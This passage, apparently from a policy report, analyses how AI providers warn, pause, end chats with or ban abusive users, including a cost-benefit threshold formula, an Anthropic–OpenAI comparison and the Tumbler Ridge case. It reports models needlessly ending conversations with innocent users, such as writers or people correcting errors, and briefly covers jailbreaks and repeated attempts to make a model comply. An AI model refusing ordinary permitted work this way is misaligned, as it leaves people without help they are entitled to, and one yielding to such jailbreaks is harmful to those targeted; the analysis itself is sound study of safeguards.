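The difference is that the woman wants to know when her husband is out so that she can avoid him, while the man wants to know when his former partner finishes work so that he can meet her. An abuser could pretend to be a victim, so the reviewer should check that the user is trying to avoid the other person throughout the history. A user who claims to be afraid of someone but keeps asking how to find them should cause concern.

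The reviewer should clear the novelist, because the victims in her story and their town are invented and her questions serve the scenes she is writing. If she later gave a character the name and working hours of a real neighbour, the reviewer should look again.

The man's denials deserve some weight, since he may be as frightened of himself as someone with intrusive thoughts. But the next night he goes back to planning, and his questions are about reaching her. The chats may not show whether he has also threatened her directly, which would make the case more worrying. Meloy and O'Toole describe an "intimacy effect", in which direct threats predict violence better the closer the relationship between the two people.

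The user has spent twenty nights working out how to confront a real woman who doesn't expect him, and lately he has been planning to bring a knife. The reviewer can't know whether he will attack her, but can still call this rehearsal of harm. Whether it also meets OpenAI's threshold for telling the police is a separate decision.

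## Choosing between a warning, a pause and a ban

Once a reviewer has decided that the man is rehearsing an attack on his former partner, the provider has to choose what to do about his account. The model already refuses some of his messages, and the provider could make it refuse more. The drawbacks of a heavier measure are justified only if it achieves something that refusals can't.

### What a ban adds to refusal

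A ban limits how many attempts a persistent user gets. In the earlier example of a model that wrongly complies once in every 200 attempts, closing the account after 40 attempts cuts the user's chance of getting the model to comply from 63 per cent to about 18, and closing it after ten cuts it to about 5. Most of the benefit therefore comes from banning early, but the user can undo that benefit by opening a new account.

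A ban also stops the man from rehearsing on that service. Refusals leave most of the rehearsal intact, because it hardly depends on answers the chatbot would refuse to give. It is unclear whether practising with a chatbot makes anyone more likely to attack, but rehearsal may make a confrontation easier, as it does a speech or a job interview.

Another reason to ban him is that the provider's own model is writing half of the conversation. This reason holds even if the ban prevents nothing. A locksmith who learns that a customer wants to get into his former partner's flat should stop teaching him to open locks, even if another locksmith would take over. OpenAI takes a similar position in its "zero-tolerance policy for using our tools to assist in committing violence".

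### What a ban can cost

A banned user may move to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware, where no provider scans the chats. Users can also retrain these models to refuse less. A malware author probably has the skill to do this. The man with the former partner might instead sign up with another large company, which would have to notice the pattern from the beginning.

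Closing his account also means the first provider can no longer see what he writes. If the account stayed open, the provider might see him choose a date. But that helps only if someone is reading closely and is prepared to act, and the model keeps answering him until they do. Leaving the account open to gather information makes little sense if nobody reads his chats for a month.

A ban can take support away from a person in crisis, possibly when they need it most, since many people who threaten violence are also suicidal. ChatGPT, for example, shows distressed users local crisis services, encourages them to contact a professional or someone they trust, and directs them to emergency help in the most serious cases. The provider can reduce this harm by leaving a page of helplines on the closed account.

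People who lose an account can also lose things that have nothing to do with the abuse. A restriction on someone's whole Google account could cut them off from their photos as well as their email. According to Microsoft's *Account suspension*, anyone the company permanently suspends forfeits all their licences, subscriptions and account balances. If the AI video company Runway rejects a user's appeal, the user gets no refund and loses access to their work, according to its *Account Suspensions for Usage Violations*.

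Some OpenAI users have complained of similar losses. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* described unverified reports of closures on 7 November 2026, in which some people said they could no longer reach their saved chats. The accusation behind a ban can also hurt an innocent user. In *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)*, a ChatGPT user claims that OpenAI closed an account by mistake, rejected the appeal and refused to consider another. Nobody has confirmed the claim.

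Anthropic limits the damage of a ban by letting consumers log in to export their data, although it may restrict the export depending on the violation. That exception is sensible, because a novelist should get her drafts back, but a man who kept notes on a woman's work shifts should not get those notes back.

### How providers escalate

The table shows the milder and harsher measures at four companies. It draws on OpenAI's report for 2024 under the EU's Digital Services Act, Anthropic's usage policy and *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, Google's *Abuse monitoring*, and the *Community Guidelines* of Midjourney, which runs an image generator.

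| | Mildest measure | In between | Harshest measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automatic warning | Loss of the service that the user misused | Closure of the account |
| Anthropic | Warning | Slower or limited access, or a suspension | Ban |
| Google (Gemini API) | Email asking about the customer's use | Usage limits or a temporary suspension | Closure, which can extend to other Google services |
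| Midjourney | Warning from a moderator | Time-out | Block from the service |

The companies don't promise to use these options in order. YouTube and Meta state how many strikes lead from one measure to the next, but none of the four companies does so for violations in these documents. Publishing a number helps honest users know where they stand, but it also lets dishonest users work out how many violations they can commit before the next penalty. A provider could publish the steps and how long a warning counts, but keep its detection thresholds secret.

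In 2024, OpenAI's system automatically tracked each account's violations and sent warnings. But human reviewers usually identified the violations that could lead to closure, so the software was mostly counting decisions people had made. This is safer than counting raw flags, since a reviewer can dismiss flags on a novelist's account.

OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* describes a warning as "a notice, not an immediate suspension" and an opportunity to change course. A user who doesn't change course may face restrictions or permanent deactivation. Elsewhere, OpenAI lists other reasons for deactivating an account, including failure to complete an identity check. It may also suspend an account temporarily to protect the user if someone seems to have broken into it.

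Anthropic warns users when it believes that their prompts violate its usage policy, and gives repeated violations as one reason for a ban. But an agricultural firm says in *Anthropic bans orgs without warning* that it lost its accounts without a warning, while its separate API account kept working and Anthropic sent it a renewal bill. A warning would have been enough unless the firm was dangerous, in which case it is hard to see why it should keep the API.

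Google may begin by emailing an API customer to understand what they are doing. This would suit the recruiter who pasted in résumés full of hacking tools, since the recruiter could explain every flag in one reply. It would work much less well with the man with the former partner, who could invent an explanation and would learn that someone was watching. Google's policy is to close an account only for serious violations and "as a last resort".

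A business that uses Google's models through Google Cloud could also lose any website or databases it keeps there. Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* warns that recurring or severe abuse, or a failure to address it, may end a customer's access to Google Cloud services.

Midjourney can remove someone from its community but let them keep using the image generator, or the other way round. Someone who harasses other members but makes harmless pictures can therefore keep making them. Midjourney is stricter about its Editor, which can alter pictures of real people. Anyone who tries to break its rules with that tool faces a suspension or a ban without a refund.

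### When one violation is enough

The companies skip warnings and pauses for the gravest conduct. In its report for 2024, OpenAI cited uploading child sexual abuse material as an example of a violation that leads to termination. It also aims to revoke access immediately when it determines that someone has committed a "bannable offense", which includes at least some violent conduct.

OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) committed the company to reporting all child sexual abuse material, "including uploads and requests", to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports, and to banning the accounts immediately. People who tried to get sexual stories about minors also faced a ban, and a report to NCMEC if apparent abuse material was involved. When the person was using another company's app, OpenAI gave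 the developer a chance to remove them, and banned the developer only if the problem persisted.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced a more gradual approach to people who try to find such material through ChatGPT. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), it works as follows:

1. ChatGPT interrupts the attempt with a warning that explains the consequences and points the person towards help.
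2. OpenAI removes the flagged conversation and pauses access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, but keeps specialist support available.
3. If the person does it again, OpenAI may impose longer restrictions.
4. Continued violations can end in closure of the account or a report to the authorities.

This is much milder than an immediate ban for a request. It probably doesn't change what happens to someone who uploads abuse images, since the new warnings are for people looking for such material and US law requires OpenAI to report apparent abuse material it finds. An upload also shows that the person already has the images, and may help investigators identify a child.

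Starting with a warning makes sense if it can deter some people. Someone frightened by his sexual interest in children might call a helpline if the warning shows one, whereas an immediate ban might only lead him to use another model. OpenAI developed its warnings with partners including the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a British charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse. Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) reports that Joel Scanlan, a researcher at the University of Tasmania, independently evaluated a trial of the warnings, but it doesn't give the results.

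The first pause would barely affect the user who keeps asking for sexual content about children, because he already waits a day between attempts. If he returned after the warning with the same request in new words, OpenAI would have good evidence that he had understood the rule and meant to break it, and should quickly move to close the account.

Deccan Chronicle reported that OpenAI may also take the milder step of pausing an account after several chats in which the user seems fixated on violence. This fits with zero tolerance for helping an attack only if OpenAI distinguishes fixation from planning. A user who writes every night about hating his old school might get a pause, but if he asks when its doors open, he should not get several more chances.

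### How sure the provider should be

A simple rule can illustrate how the evidence a provider needs depends on the sanction. The numbers are invented, and none of these companies describes using the rule.

Let *p* be the chance that the user is a real abuser, *H* the harm at stake if he is, *r* the share of that harm the sanction would prevent, and *W* the cost of sanctioning an innocent user. If the provider acts, it prevents harm worth *rH* with probability *p*, so the expected benefit is *prH*. It imposes the cost *W* on an innocent person with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*W*. Acting is better than doing nothing when

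*prH* > (1 − *p*)*W*

Adding *pW* to both sides gives *p*(*W* + *rH*) > *W*, and therefore

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *rH*)

We can measure harm in units of what an ordinary innocent user loses when banned, so *W* = 1 for a ban. *H* has to reflect that most people who rehearse violence may never commit it. If an attack is 5,000 times as bad as a wrongful ban, and one in a hundred people who rehearse one would carry it out, *H* is 50.

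| Sanction | *W* | *H* | *r* | The provider should act if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban over planned violence | 1 | 50 | 0.2 | 9% |
| Pause over planned violence | 0.1 | 50 | 0.1 | 2% |
| Ban for a minor harm | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 80% |

The provider needs far less certainty to act against a possible attack than against a minor nuisance. It also needs less certainty to pause a user than to ban one, because an innocent user loses so little from a pause. This holds even though the pause in this example prevents only half as much harm as the ban.

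The formula compares each sanction with doing nothing, so it doesn't show which of two sanctions is better when both pass. At *p* = 10 per cent, the ban over planned violence has a net benefit of 0.1 (1 minus 0.9), while the pause has a net benefit of 0.41 (0.5 minus 0.09). The ban is better only when *p* is above about 15 per cent. With these numbers, a provider should do nothing to the account below 2 per cent, pause it between 2 and 15 per cent, and ban the user above that.

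In the earlier example of a classifier for rehearsal of harm, less than 1 per cent of flagged users were rehearsing an attack. That is enough to justify human review, but too low even for a pause. After review the figure was about 30 per cent, which is enough for a ban.

Providers rarely publish real values of *p*, but OpenAI's new image classifier for child sexual abuse material gives a rough idea. Newsroom America reports that one early partner, fal, confirmed 72 per cent of the tool's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At another, invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. Both rates are above a threshold of 9 per cent but below one of 80 per cent. However, a reviewer can tell what an image shows with more certainty than they can judge a man's intentions towards his former partner.

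The most doubtful number is *r*. Studies of social media bans didn't measure whether banned people dropped their plans, so 0.2 could easily be ten times too high. At 0.02, the threshold for a ban over planned violence would rise from 9 to 50 per cent. *r* can also be negative. If losing the account made the man angrier, cut him off from the helpline and moved his planning somewhere nobody could see it, the ban would increase the danger, and even certainty about his intentions wouldn't justify it on these grounds.

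The provider has more control over *W*. If losing a whole Google account were ten times as bad as losing access to Gemini, and closing the account prevented no more violence than removing access to Gemini, the threshold for closing it would be 50 per cent instead of 9. A provider should therefore usually restrict only the AI product, unless the person is also using their email for the abuse.

Banning a whole organisation is even harder to justify. Suppose a company has 60 employees and the provider is certain that one of them is planning an attack. Banning all 60 would prevent ten units of harm but do one unit of harm to each of the other 59 people. Banning only the one employee would prevent the same attack without harming the others, so it matters a lot whether the provider can tell the employees apart.

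### What the formula leaves out

The formula adds up the harm a ban prevents and the harm it causes, regardless of who bears it. In the classifier example, 855 rehearsers and about 2,000 innocent users remained after review. Banning them all would prevent 8,550 units of harm and cause 2,000, so a ban is justified under the formula. But those 2,000 people have done nothing wrong, and many of them would be novelists or security researchers who face the same risk of a wrongful ban every year.

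A criminal court wouldn't accept that trade, because it requires proof beyond reasonable doubt even when acquitting a guilty person would be dangerous. A ban is much milder than prison, so a provider doesn't need to be that sure. It could still refuse to ban anyone permanently unless abuse is more likely than not, and pause the less certain cases while it investigates. In the example, pausing everyone would prevent 4,275 units of harm and cause innocent users only 200. The net benefit would fall from 6,550 to 4,075, which is a substantial loss for the sake of fairness if the numbers are anywhere near right.

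A warning can also provide better evidence of whether a user is an abuser, which the formula ignores. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a user is an abuser. If 60 per cent of abusers repeat the conduct after a warning and only 5 per cent of innocent users do, a repetition raises the chance to 75 per cent. But if the innocent users are like the novelist, whose ordinary work keeps setting off the classifier, they might also repeat it 60 per cent of the time, and a repetition would leave the chance at 20 per cent.

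Warnings are most useful for conduct that an innocent person could easily stop. They are less useful against planned violence, because the user may become more careful and waiting to see what he does next could be disastrous.

The formula also leaves out deterrence, because it counts only what the sanctioned user would have done. Other people may notice when an account disappears from a social network, but hardly anyone notices when a provider bans a private chatbot user. Such a ban can deter others only if they know the rule and expect the provider to enforce it. OpenAI's new warning reaches people while they are breaking the rule, so it will probably deter them more than a stranger's ban that they never see.

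Enforcement can deter innocent people as well. The agricultural firm, which could only guess at the reason for its ban, complained, "We can’t know and can’t avoid it." A company in that position might stop asking about legitimate subjects. Every unexplained ban adds to this harm, but *W* covers only the user who lost the account.

The formula also gives no weight to what a guilty user loses. This seems acceptable for someone planning an assault, but it gives odd results for the man who torments the model. The transcript shows clearly what he did, so *p* is close to 1, and the formula would justify a ban for any harm above zero. The main uncertainty is whether he harms anyone at all. A provider therefore needs a separate requirement that the sanction be proportionate to the conduct.

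The formula also leaves out the provider's reason to withdraw its own help. If *r* were zero, a ban would never be justified under the formula, yet the provider would still have a reason to stop its model from helping a man prepare to confront a woman with a knife. In his case, that reason and the reviewer's finding are together enough to justify a ban, unless there is good evidence that closing the account would put her in more danger. Before closing the account, the provider should decide whether to alert anyone, because afterwards it will learn nothing more from his chats.

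### What the number of bans can show

Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 690,000 in the first half of 2025, according to a later update (Anthropic, 2025). It banned 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026) and 11.4 million in the following six months, nearly eight times as many (Anthropic, 2026).

These totals can't show how many people Anthropic banned for sustained abuse. Anthropic combines bans under the usage policy with bans for breaking the terms of service or using Claude from an unsupported region, and doesn't break the totals down by reason. They could include people who signed up from an unsupported region and never sent a message.

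The totals count accounts rather than people, so if Anthropic closes a thousand accounts opened by one spammer, the total rises by a thousand. The increase in 2026 could reflect more abuse, more automated sign-ups, stricter enforcement of regional limits, better detection or more users.

The totals may also not measure the same thing throughout. In its 2025 updates, Anthropic described bans only as a response to violations of its usage policy. Since January 2026, it has also listed its consumer and commercial terms and its regional policy. It may have started counting more kinds of bans, or just described the same count more fully.

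Anthropic publishes separate figures on child safety. It made 15,079 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, 12,614 of them from matching uploads with known child abuse images. Even if every report had led to the ban of a different account, those bans would be only about 0.13 per cent of all bans. The figures also don't show how often a user had committed this kind of abuse before.

Anthropic could make the totals much more informative by publishing the reason for each group of bans, how many of the accounts had earlier confirmed violations, and how many of their owners had received a warning. It could also publish how many people received a warning and never needed a ban.

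## Whether ending conversations can replace action against the account

A ban seems too harsh for a user who torments the model, since it is unclear whether he harms anyone. Anthropic has the milder option of letting Claude end the chat without acting against his account. If that is enough, a provider may never need to act against accounts like his. The provider might also be tempted to rely on ending chats for more dangerous users, because an innocent person loses little if one chat is ended by mistake.

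### How Claude ends a chat

In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat apps, mainly as part of its research on AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that matter morally. The model ends a chat by calling a tool, a command it can issue during a conversation. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) reports that the tool's instructions told Claude Opus 4 to end a chat only as a last resort, after many attempts to redirect the conversation, and to warn the user explicitly first.

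Anthropic also directs Claude not to end a chat when the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else. If a user asks Claude to end a chat, Claude checks that they understand the closure is permanent.

A user can't send new messages in an ended chat but can start another chat immediately. They can also edit an earlier message in the ended chat and continue from there. Anthropic allows this so that people don't lose long, important conversations, but an abusive user can use it to reword the message before Claude's first refusal. Claude normally works from the current version of the chat, so it won't see the refusals and the warning that followed the original message.

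EconoTimes reports that Claude may now end extreme conversations in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as well as on the original chat apps at Claude.ai. It is unclear which current models have this ability. People who use Claude through another company's product may never encounter it, because a business that uses the API usually stores the conversation itself and resends it with each request. In that case, Anthropic can refuse a request but can't close the conversation.

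Anthropic expected the vast majority of users never to notice Claude's ability to end conversations. The company has published no figures on how often Claude uses it, according to Goa (2026) in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*.

### What models do when they can leave

Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic examined the model's self-reported preferences and behavior. It found a strong preference against harmful tasks and a pattern of "apparent distress" when real users sought harmful content. In simulated conversations that the model could end, it tended to end harmful ones, mostly when users persisted after it had repeatedly refused and tried to change the subject.

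These tests suggest that Claude will use the tool in roughly the situations Anthropic intended, but they are much weaker evidence that Claude suffers in them. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, so a model without feelings could show the same consistent aversion. It could also have learned from human writing how to describe distress. Anthropic remains "highly uncertain" about Claude's moral status.

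Ensign and colleagues tested many more models. Ensign was in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, and Fish works for the company. They gave models three ways to leave:

- Tool: the model can call a command to leave, as Claude does.
- Phrase: the model can write a particular string of characters to leave.
- Question: after a reply, the researchers insert a temporary message asking whether the model wants to continue.

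To estimate how often models would leave conversations in ordinary use, the researchers used real conversations between people and ChatGPT or similar services. Three open-weight models wrote a new reply to every user message, and the researchers counted a conversation if the model left at any point. The models left between 0.28 and 32 per cent of conversations, depending on the model and the method.

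The true rates are probably lower, for two reasons. The earlier replies in each conversation came from a different model, which may have raised the rate by up to four times, for reasons the researchers couldn't fully explain. The question method also produced many false exits. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, favoured leaving in 8,319 conversations, but 1,852 of these (22 per cent) were mistakes. For example, if the user had been asking for translations, the model might translate the researchers' question instead of answering it. After adjusting for both problems, the researchers estimated that models would leave 0.06 to 7 per cent of real conversations.

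Asking Qwen to confirm its choice caught only three of the 1,852 mistakes, or 166 when the model reasoned in writing before answering.

The researchers also built a test set of 1,630 single requests to compare more models. The median rate of leaving was 1.7 per cent for OpenAI's models, 2.2 per cent for Anthropic's and 3.9 per cent for open-weight models. But the set contains no sustained abuse or repeated requests, so it can't show how often a model would leave a user like the man who torments it. The models also knew that their choice wouldn't affect the conversation, and they might choose differently if it did.

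The study is more useful for showing which innocent users might lose a chat. Some models left when a user correctly pointed out an error, wrote in capital letters, or discussed mental health or writer's block. Horror and role-play could also make them leave. The novelist's work involves both when she has the model speak as a torturer, so she could lose a chat in the middle of a chapter. Claude's instruction to use the tool only as a last resort should prevent many of these mistakes, though Ensign and colleagues warn that it may also prevent some justified exits.

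In 2023, users complained that Microsoft's Bing Chat ended conversations too often. A classifier could trigger an ending, and Microsoft also instructed the chatbot to stop when an exchange became confrontational. Ensign and colleagues think the endings were excessive probably because Microsoft used them mainly to avoid controversial replies rather than to protect the model.

### Anthropic's rule against cruelty to its models

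Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic has prohibited "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". Goa quotes Anthropic's explanation that the rule covers only extreme cases, in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose". The rule exempts ordinary frustration, such as a programmer swearing at Claude for breaking their code, as well as pushback, dark creative themes, and testing or research on models.

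These exceptions depend on the user's purpose, which is easy to lie about. The man who orders Claude to beg could call it an experiment. A reviewer could check whether he ever changes one thing at a time, compares the results or asks a question the exchange might answer. If he has repeated the same humiliation for hours, he probably isn't doing research.

Sood reported a reply on X in which Edwin of Claudedevs said that ending conversations will remain the primary way to deal with such abuse. Some coverage went further, such as Verona's *Anthropic Wants You To Stop Being Mean to Their AI Chatbots* (2026), which said Anthropic would start banning people who are cruel to its AI. The Stochastic Parrot's *The Claude 'Ban'* (2026), a machine-written audit of the coverage, compared 13 headlines with the policy and rated eight as stretched.

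Still, Anthropic can suspend or ban someone for breaking this rule, because its general right to act on suspected violations makes no exception for cruelty to models. It also describes ending conversations as the primary response, which leaves room for others. But Anthropic hasn't explained when it would do more than end conversations, so the man can't tell whether opening a tenth chat puts his account at risk.

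The main argument for the rule is that Claude might be able to suffer. Fish put the chance that AI is conscious at 15 per cent in 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6's estimate for itself was 15 to 20 per cent, according to Goa. Neither number is a reliable measurement, because nobody has a reliable test for consciousness and a model's estimate may only reflect what people have written about the subject. But the argument doesn't depend on a precise number. Anthropic describes conversation ending as a precaution with little downside, and even a small chance of preventing suffering could justify closing a chat that has no purpose. A ban harms the user much more, so the same small chance is a weaker justification for one.

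Another argument concerns the user's character. Harkness (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude cruelty policy risks humanising AI*, draws on Immanuel Kant, who thought we have a duty to ourselves not to treat animals cruelly, because cruelty dulls compassion and makes us treat other people worse. Cruelty to a chatbot could do the same even if the chatbot feels nothing. This depends on whether tormenting a chatbot makes people crueller, and it might just let some of them vent. Even if it does make them crueller, closing a chat would do little about the habit if the user can open another.

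SmarterArticles' *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude* (2026) adds that the rule could protect others, including people the user talks to later and future models trained on records of how people treated earlier ones. A provider could address the risk to future models more directly by leaving abusive chats out of the training data.

Critics mostly reject the idea that a model can be a victim. Verona quotes Barry Scannell, of the Irish law firm William Fry, who wrote that "you can’t be cruel to numbers and maths". Goa notes that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, and Pope Leo XIV have rejected the idea that AI could be conscious. William Hughes mocked the rule in The A.V. Club's *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends* and suggested that the same update's limits on weapons, propaganda and surveillance matter more to most people.

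If these critics are right, the argument from Claude's welfare fails, but the argument about the user's character could still hold. Harkness's title points to a different concern, that the policy may encourage people to see AI as human. This could do harm if it led lonely or distressed users to trust a chatbot as they would a friend. Anthropic could reduce the risk by telling a user that the chat has closed because of the rule, without suggesting that he has hurt Claude's feelings.

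### How OpenAI's plan differs

To protect people, OpenAI announced a plan on 30 October 2026 for ChatGPT to close a chat automatically if the user seems preoccupied with violence or with badly hurting someone. Several such closures could lead to a temporary pause of the account, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026). A new chat therefore wouldn't give the user a completely fresh start, whereas it usually does with Claude.

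OpenAI also plans to make ChatGPT more cautious about sharing information that could be misused with users whose recent chats show warning signs of violence. This caution could affect a user before any chat has ended. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI is working with experts in mental health and violence prevention on automated ways to step in earlier.

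OpenAI expected the new safeguards to start rolling out "in the next few weeks". It is unclear whether chat endings had reached users by early December. OpenAI hasn't specified how many ended chats would lead to a pause or how long the pause would last.

The two companies differ most when someone may be in danger. Anthropic tells Claude to keep the chat open if there is an imminent risk of harm, while OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be able to close a chat with someone fixated on hurting another person. The policies would conflict only for someone who is both fixated on violence and about to commit it.

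Keeping the chat open gives the model a chance to calm the user down or persuade him to call a helpline. It also lets him rehearse his plan if the model keeps answering questions about it. Closing the chat stops the rehearsal for the moment, but a desperate person may take it as another rejection. A provider could avoid both problems by refusing to discuss the plan while keeping crisis support open. OpenAI does something similar when it pauses access for people who look for child sexual abuse material but leaves specialist support available to them.

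### Would it be enough for the man who torments the model?

If an abusive user opens a new chat whenever one closes, the effect of ending chats depends on how soon the model ends each one. Suppose he sends a message every minute and needs half a minute to open a new chat. If Claude ended each chat after twenty messages, he would spend only about 2 per cent of his time reopening chats. If Claude ended each chat after his first cruel message, he would spend a third of his time that way. But a model that ended chats so quickly would also cut off many people who were just frustrated, which is why Anthropic made ending chats a last resort.

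Some users would probably stop once the chat closed, because they had calmed down or no longer found the abuse entertaining. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many. The company could find out by checking how often users start another abusive chat within a day of the first one closing.

Whether repeatedly ending conversations is enough also depends on the kind of harm. If a model can suffer and its distress builds up over a conversation, ending the chat prevents the worst of it, and a new chat starts without the earlier abuse. If every cruel message does the same harm, ending chats barely reduces the total. If the model feels nothing, ending chats still stops Anthropic's product from playing along with the abuse, which may be all Anthropic needs.

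A ban might not reduce the total either, because he could move to an open-weight model on his own computer, where only he could end the session. SmarterArticles describes the AI Torture Chamber, a project in which someone altered the internal workings of a small Alibaba model to produce expressions of pain. A provider worried about the suffering of models in general would have to consider that banning him could just change which model he torments.

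Ending conversations is therefore a reasonable first response to him and may often be enough. Anthropic would have more reason to act against his account if he kept returning after many endings, but a short pause would be easier to justify than a ban.

### Would it be enough for the man with the former partner?

Claude's tool for ending chats would not stop the man from planning against his former partner, or alert anyone else that she is at risk. Most of his messages look ordinary, so Claude would often have no reason to end the chat. If it did recognise that he might be about to hurt her, Anthropic's instructions would require it to keep the chat open.

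The user also starts a new conversation every night. Unless a memory feature carries something over, the model on the twentieth night may not have access to the first nineteen conversations. It might receive only a question about where a woman parks, though the provider could have stored all the earlier conversations. The provider therefore has to base its decision about him on the account's history and can't leave it to the model in each chat.

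OpenAI's plan would do better if the system recognised fixation in several of his chats, since the pause would at least interrupt his access. But the system could easily miss him, because someone who asks whether her shift ends at nine or ten is much harder to recognise as fixated than someone who writes "I want to kill her" every night. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT to set limits when a conversation starts moving towards threats, yet he may never write one. Neither a pause nor an ended chat would warn his former partner.

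He may also learn from an ending what to avoid mentioning. If ChatGPT closed the chat after he mentioned the knife, he could leave it out the next night and ask only what to say when she comes outside. The provider would then see a less alarming conversation, although his plan hadn't changed. Ensign and colleagues list a similar risk, that users may learn to prevent endings without stopping the conduct that causes them.

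Ending chats doesn't solve the problem of repeated forbidden requests either, because unlike a ban, it doesn't limit how many a user can make. In the earlier malware example, a user who made 200 attempts would need forty chats if the model ended each one after five, but his chance of success would still be 63 per cent. It could be higher in practice, because a model in a new chat can't see his earlier requests.

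### Using ended chats as a signal

The model may not know about earlier chats, but the provider can count how many the model has ended on the same account, and that count could be useful evidence. Claude's instructions require an explicit warning before it ends a chat, so someone with three ended chats has probably continued after three warnings. The man who torments the model would then find it hard to argue that he didn't realise he was breaking a rule.

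By tracking when models end conversations, a provider may also detect abuse that it would miss if it counted only refusals. Ensign and colleagues tested two small Qwen models with jailbreak prompts, which made the models refuse less often but tended to make them leave conversations more often. In up to 34 per cent of cases, a jailbroken model complied with a request but would leave the conversation when given the option, compared with 0 to 2 per cent without a jailbreak.

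It is unclear whether large commercial models behave the same way. Even if they do, an ended chat may add little evidence beyond a classifier's flag, because Anthropic's classifiers are also Claude models and could misread the novelist's torture scene for the same reason as the model in the chat.

A provider also shouldn't count every ended conversation against the user. Some people ask Claude to end a chat just to see it happen. Others might have a chat ended because they correctly told the model it was wrong. Among the conversations that made a model leave, Ensign and colleagues had to set aside 728 about fish dying from farts, probably all from a single user. An automatic count would make this person look like one of the worst offenders on the service, although the stories seem harmless and a reviewer would recognize that within a few minutes.

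A provider may end too many chats for people to review them all. At the researchers' lowest estimate of 0.06 per cent, a service with 100 million conversations a day would end 60,000 of them. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take 10,000 hours, or an eight-hour day for 1,250 people. Claude probably ends far fewer because its instructions for ending chats are stricter. But Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that already can't keep up with disturbing ChatGPT messages, so even a modest number of extra cases could delay urgent ones.

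The provider should therefore rank ended chats by how serious the possible harm is. One ended chat that mentions a real person's movements should reach a reviewer before a user's tenth that contains only insults. Having no ended chats should never count in a user's favour, since the man with the former partner might plan for weeks without having a chat ended.

### When the model's judgement becomes a penalty

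Closing one chat by mistake does little harm, so a provider can leave that decision to a model. The harm is greater if several closed chats lead to an account pause, because the user can then lose access to all their work after a model makes the same mistake a few times.

Models are also inconsistent about when they leave a conversation, which would make penalties based on leaving unfair. Ensign and colleagues found that the wording of the instructions changed how often models left. Which requests made them leave depended on whether they did so by calling a tool, writing a phrase or answering a question. Rates also varied widely between models. Two users who sent the same messages could therefore get different penalties because they used different models, or because the provider edited its instructions between their conversations.

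In a case of cruelty, the model would also be judging conduct directed at itself. People usually want someone other than the alleged victim to decide on a punishment, even when they believe the victim. An independent decision is more important here because it is unclear whether there is a victim at all.

Auren, a personal-growth app built on Claude, goes further than Anthropic by letting the model block a user from all chats for as long as it chooses, even permanently. According to Ensign and colleagues, permanent blocks tend to happen only after abuse or serious violations of the terms. But a user who has told the app about his private life could lose access without any person reading the conversation. In Europe, such a block might also count as a solely automated decision if it affected him significantly.

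Penalties could also distort the model's behaviour. Each pause reduces use of the service and may lose the provider a subscription, so the provider might train the model to leave conversations less often, even when leaving is right. The rate of leaving would then be weaker evidence of the model's preferences, and learning about those preferences was one of the reasons for giving it the option. Ensign and colleagues warn that training for helpfulness may already suppress signals such as reported distress. Users who had lost two chats might also stop telling the model that it was wrong, in case they lost their account after a third.

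A provider can still use ended conversations in account enforcement without letting the model decide the penalty. It could warn users after the first ended conversation that more may lead to a review, and have a person confirm that the conversations contained abuse before it pauses an account for long. If it uses automatic pauses, it should limit them to a few hours and not count conversations that the user asked the model to end.

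Ensign and colleagues suggest timeouts that grow longer with repeated or very serious abuse and apply first to one chat, then to the whole account. This would suit the man who torments the model. A three-hour account timeout after his third ended chat would interrupt him far more than ending a fourth, and if the model had misjudged him, he would have his account back the same day.

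## When a ban is not enough: second accounts, police and parents

After a ban, the user can still come back through another account, and nobody outside the company learns what the provider knew. Both problems mattered in the Tumbler Ridge shooting, which has become the main test case for when a provider should tell the police about a user.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, an automated system at OpenAI flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI closed the account for a violation but did not refer her, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning", as O'Leary (2026), its vice-president of global policy, later wrote to Canada's AI minister.

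Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for recognising people who return after a ban, but it missed her.

On 10 February 2026, when she was 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. The police had already been in contact with her several times, and she had been detained under the Mental Health Act more than once, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026).

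OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack. OpenAI found the attacker's second account only after her name became public. O'Leary wrote in her letter of 26 February that OpenAI would refer the first account to the police if it discovered the account today.

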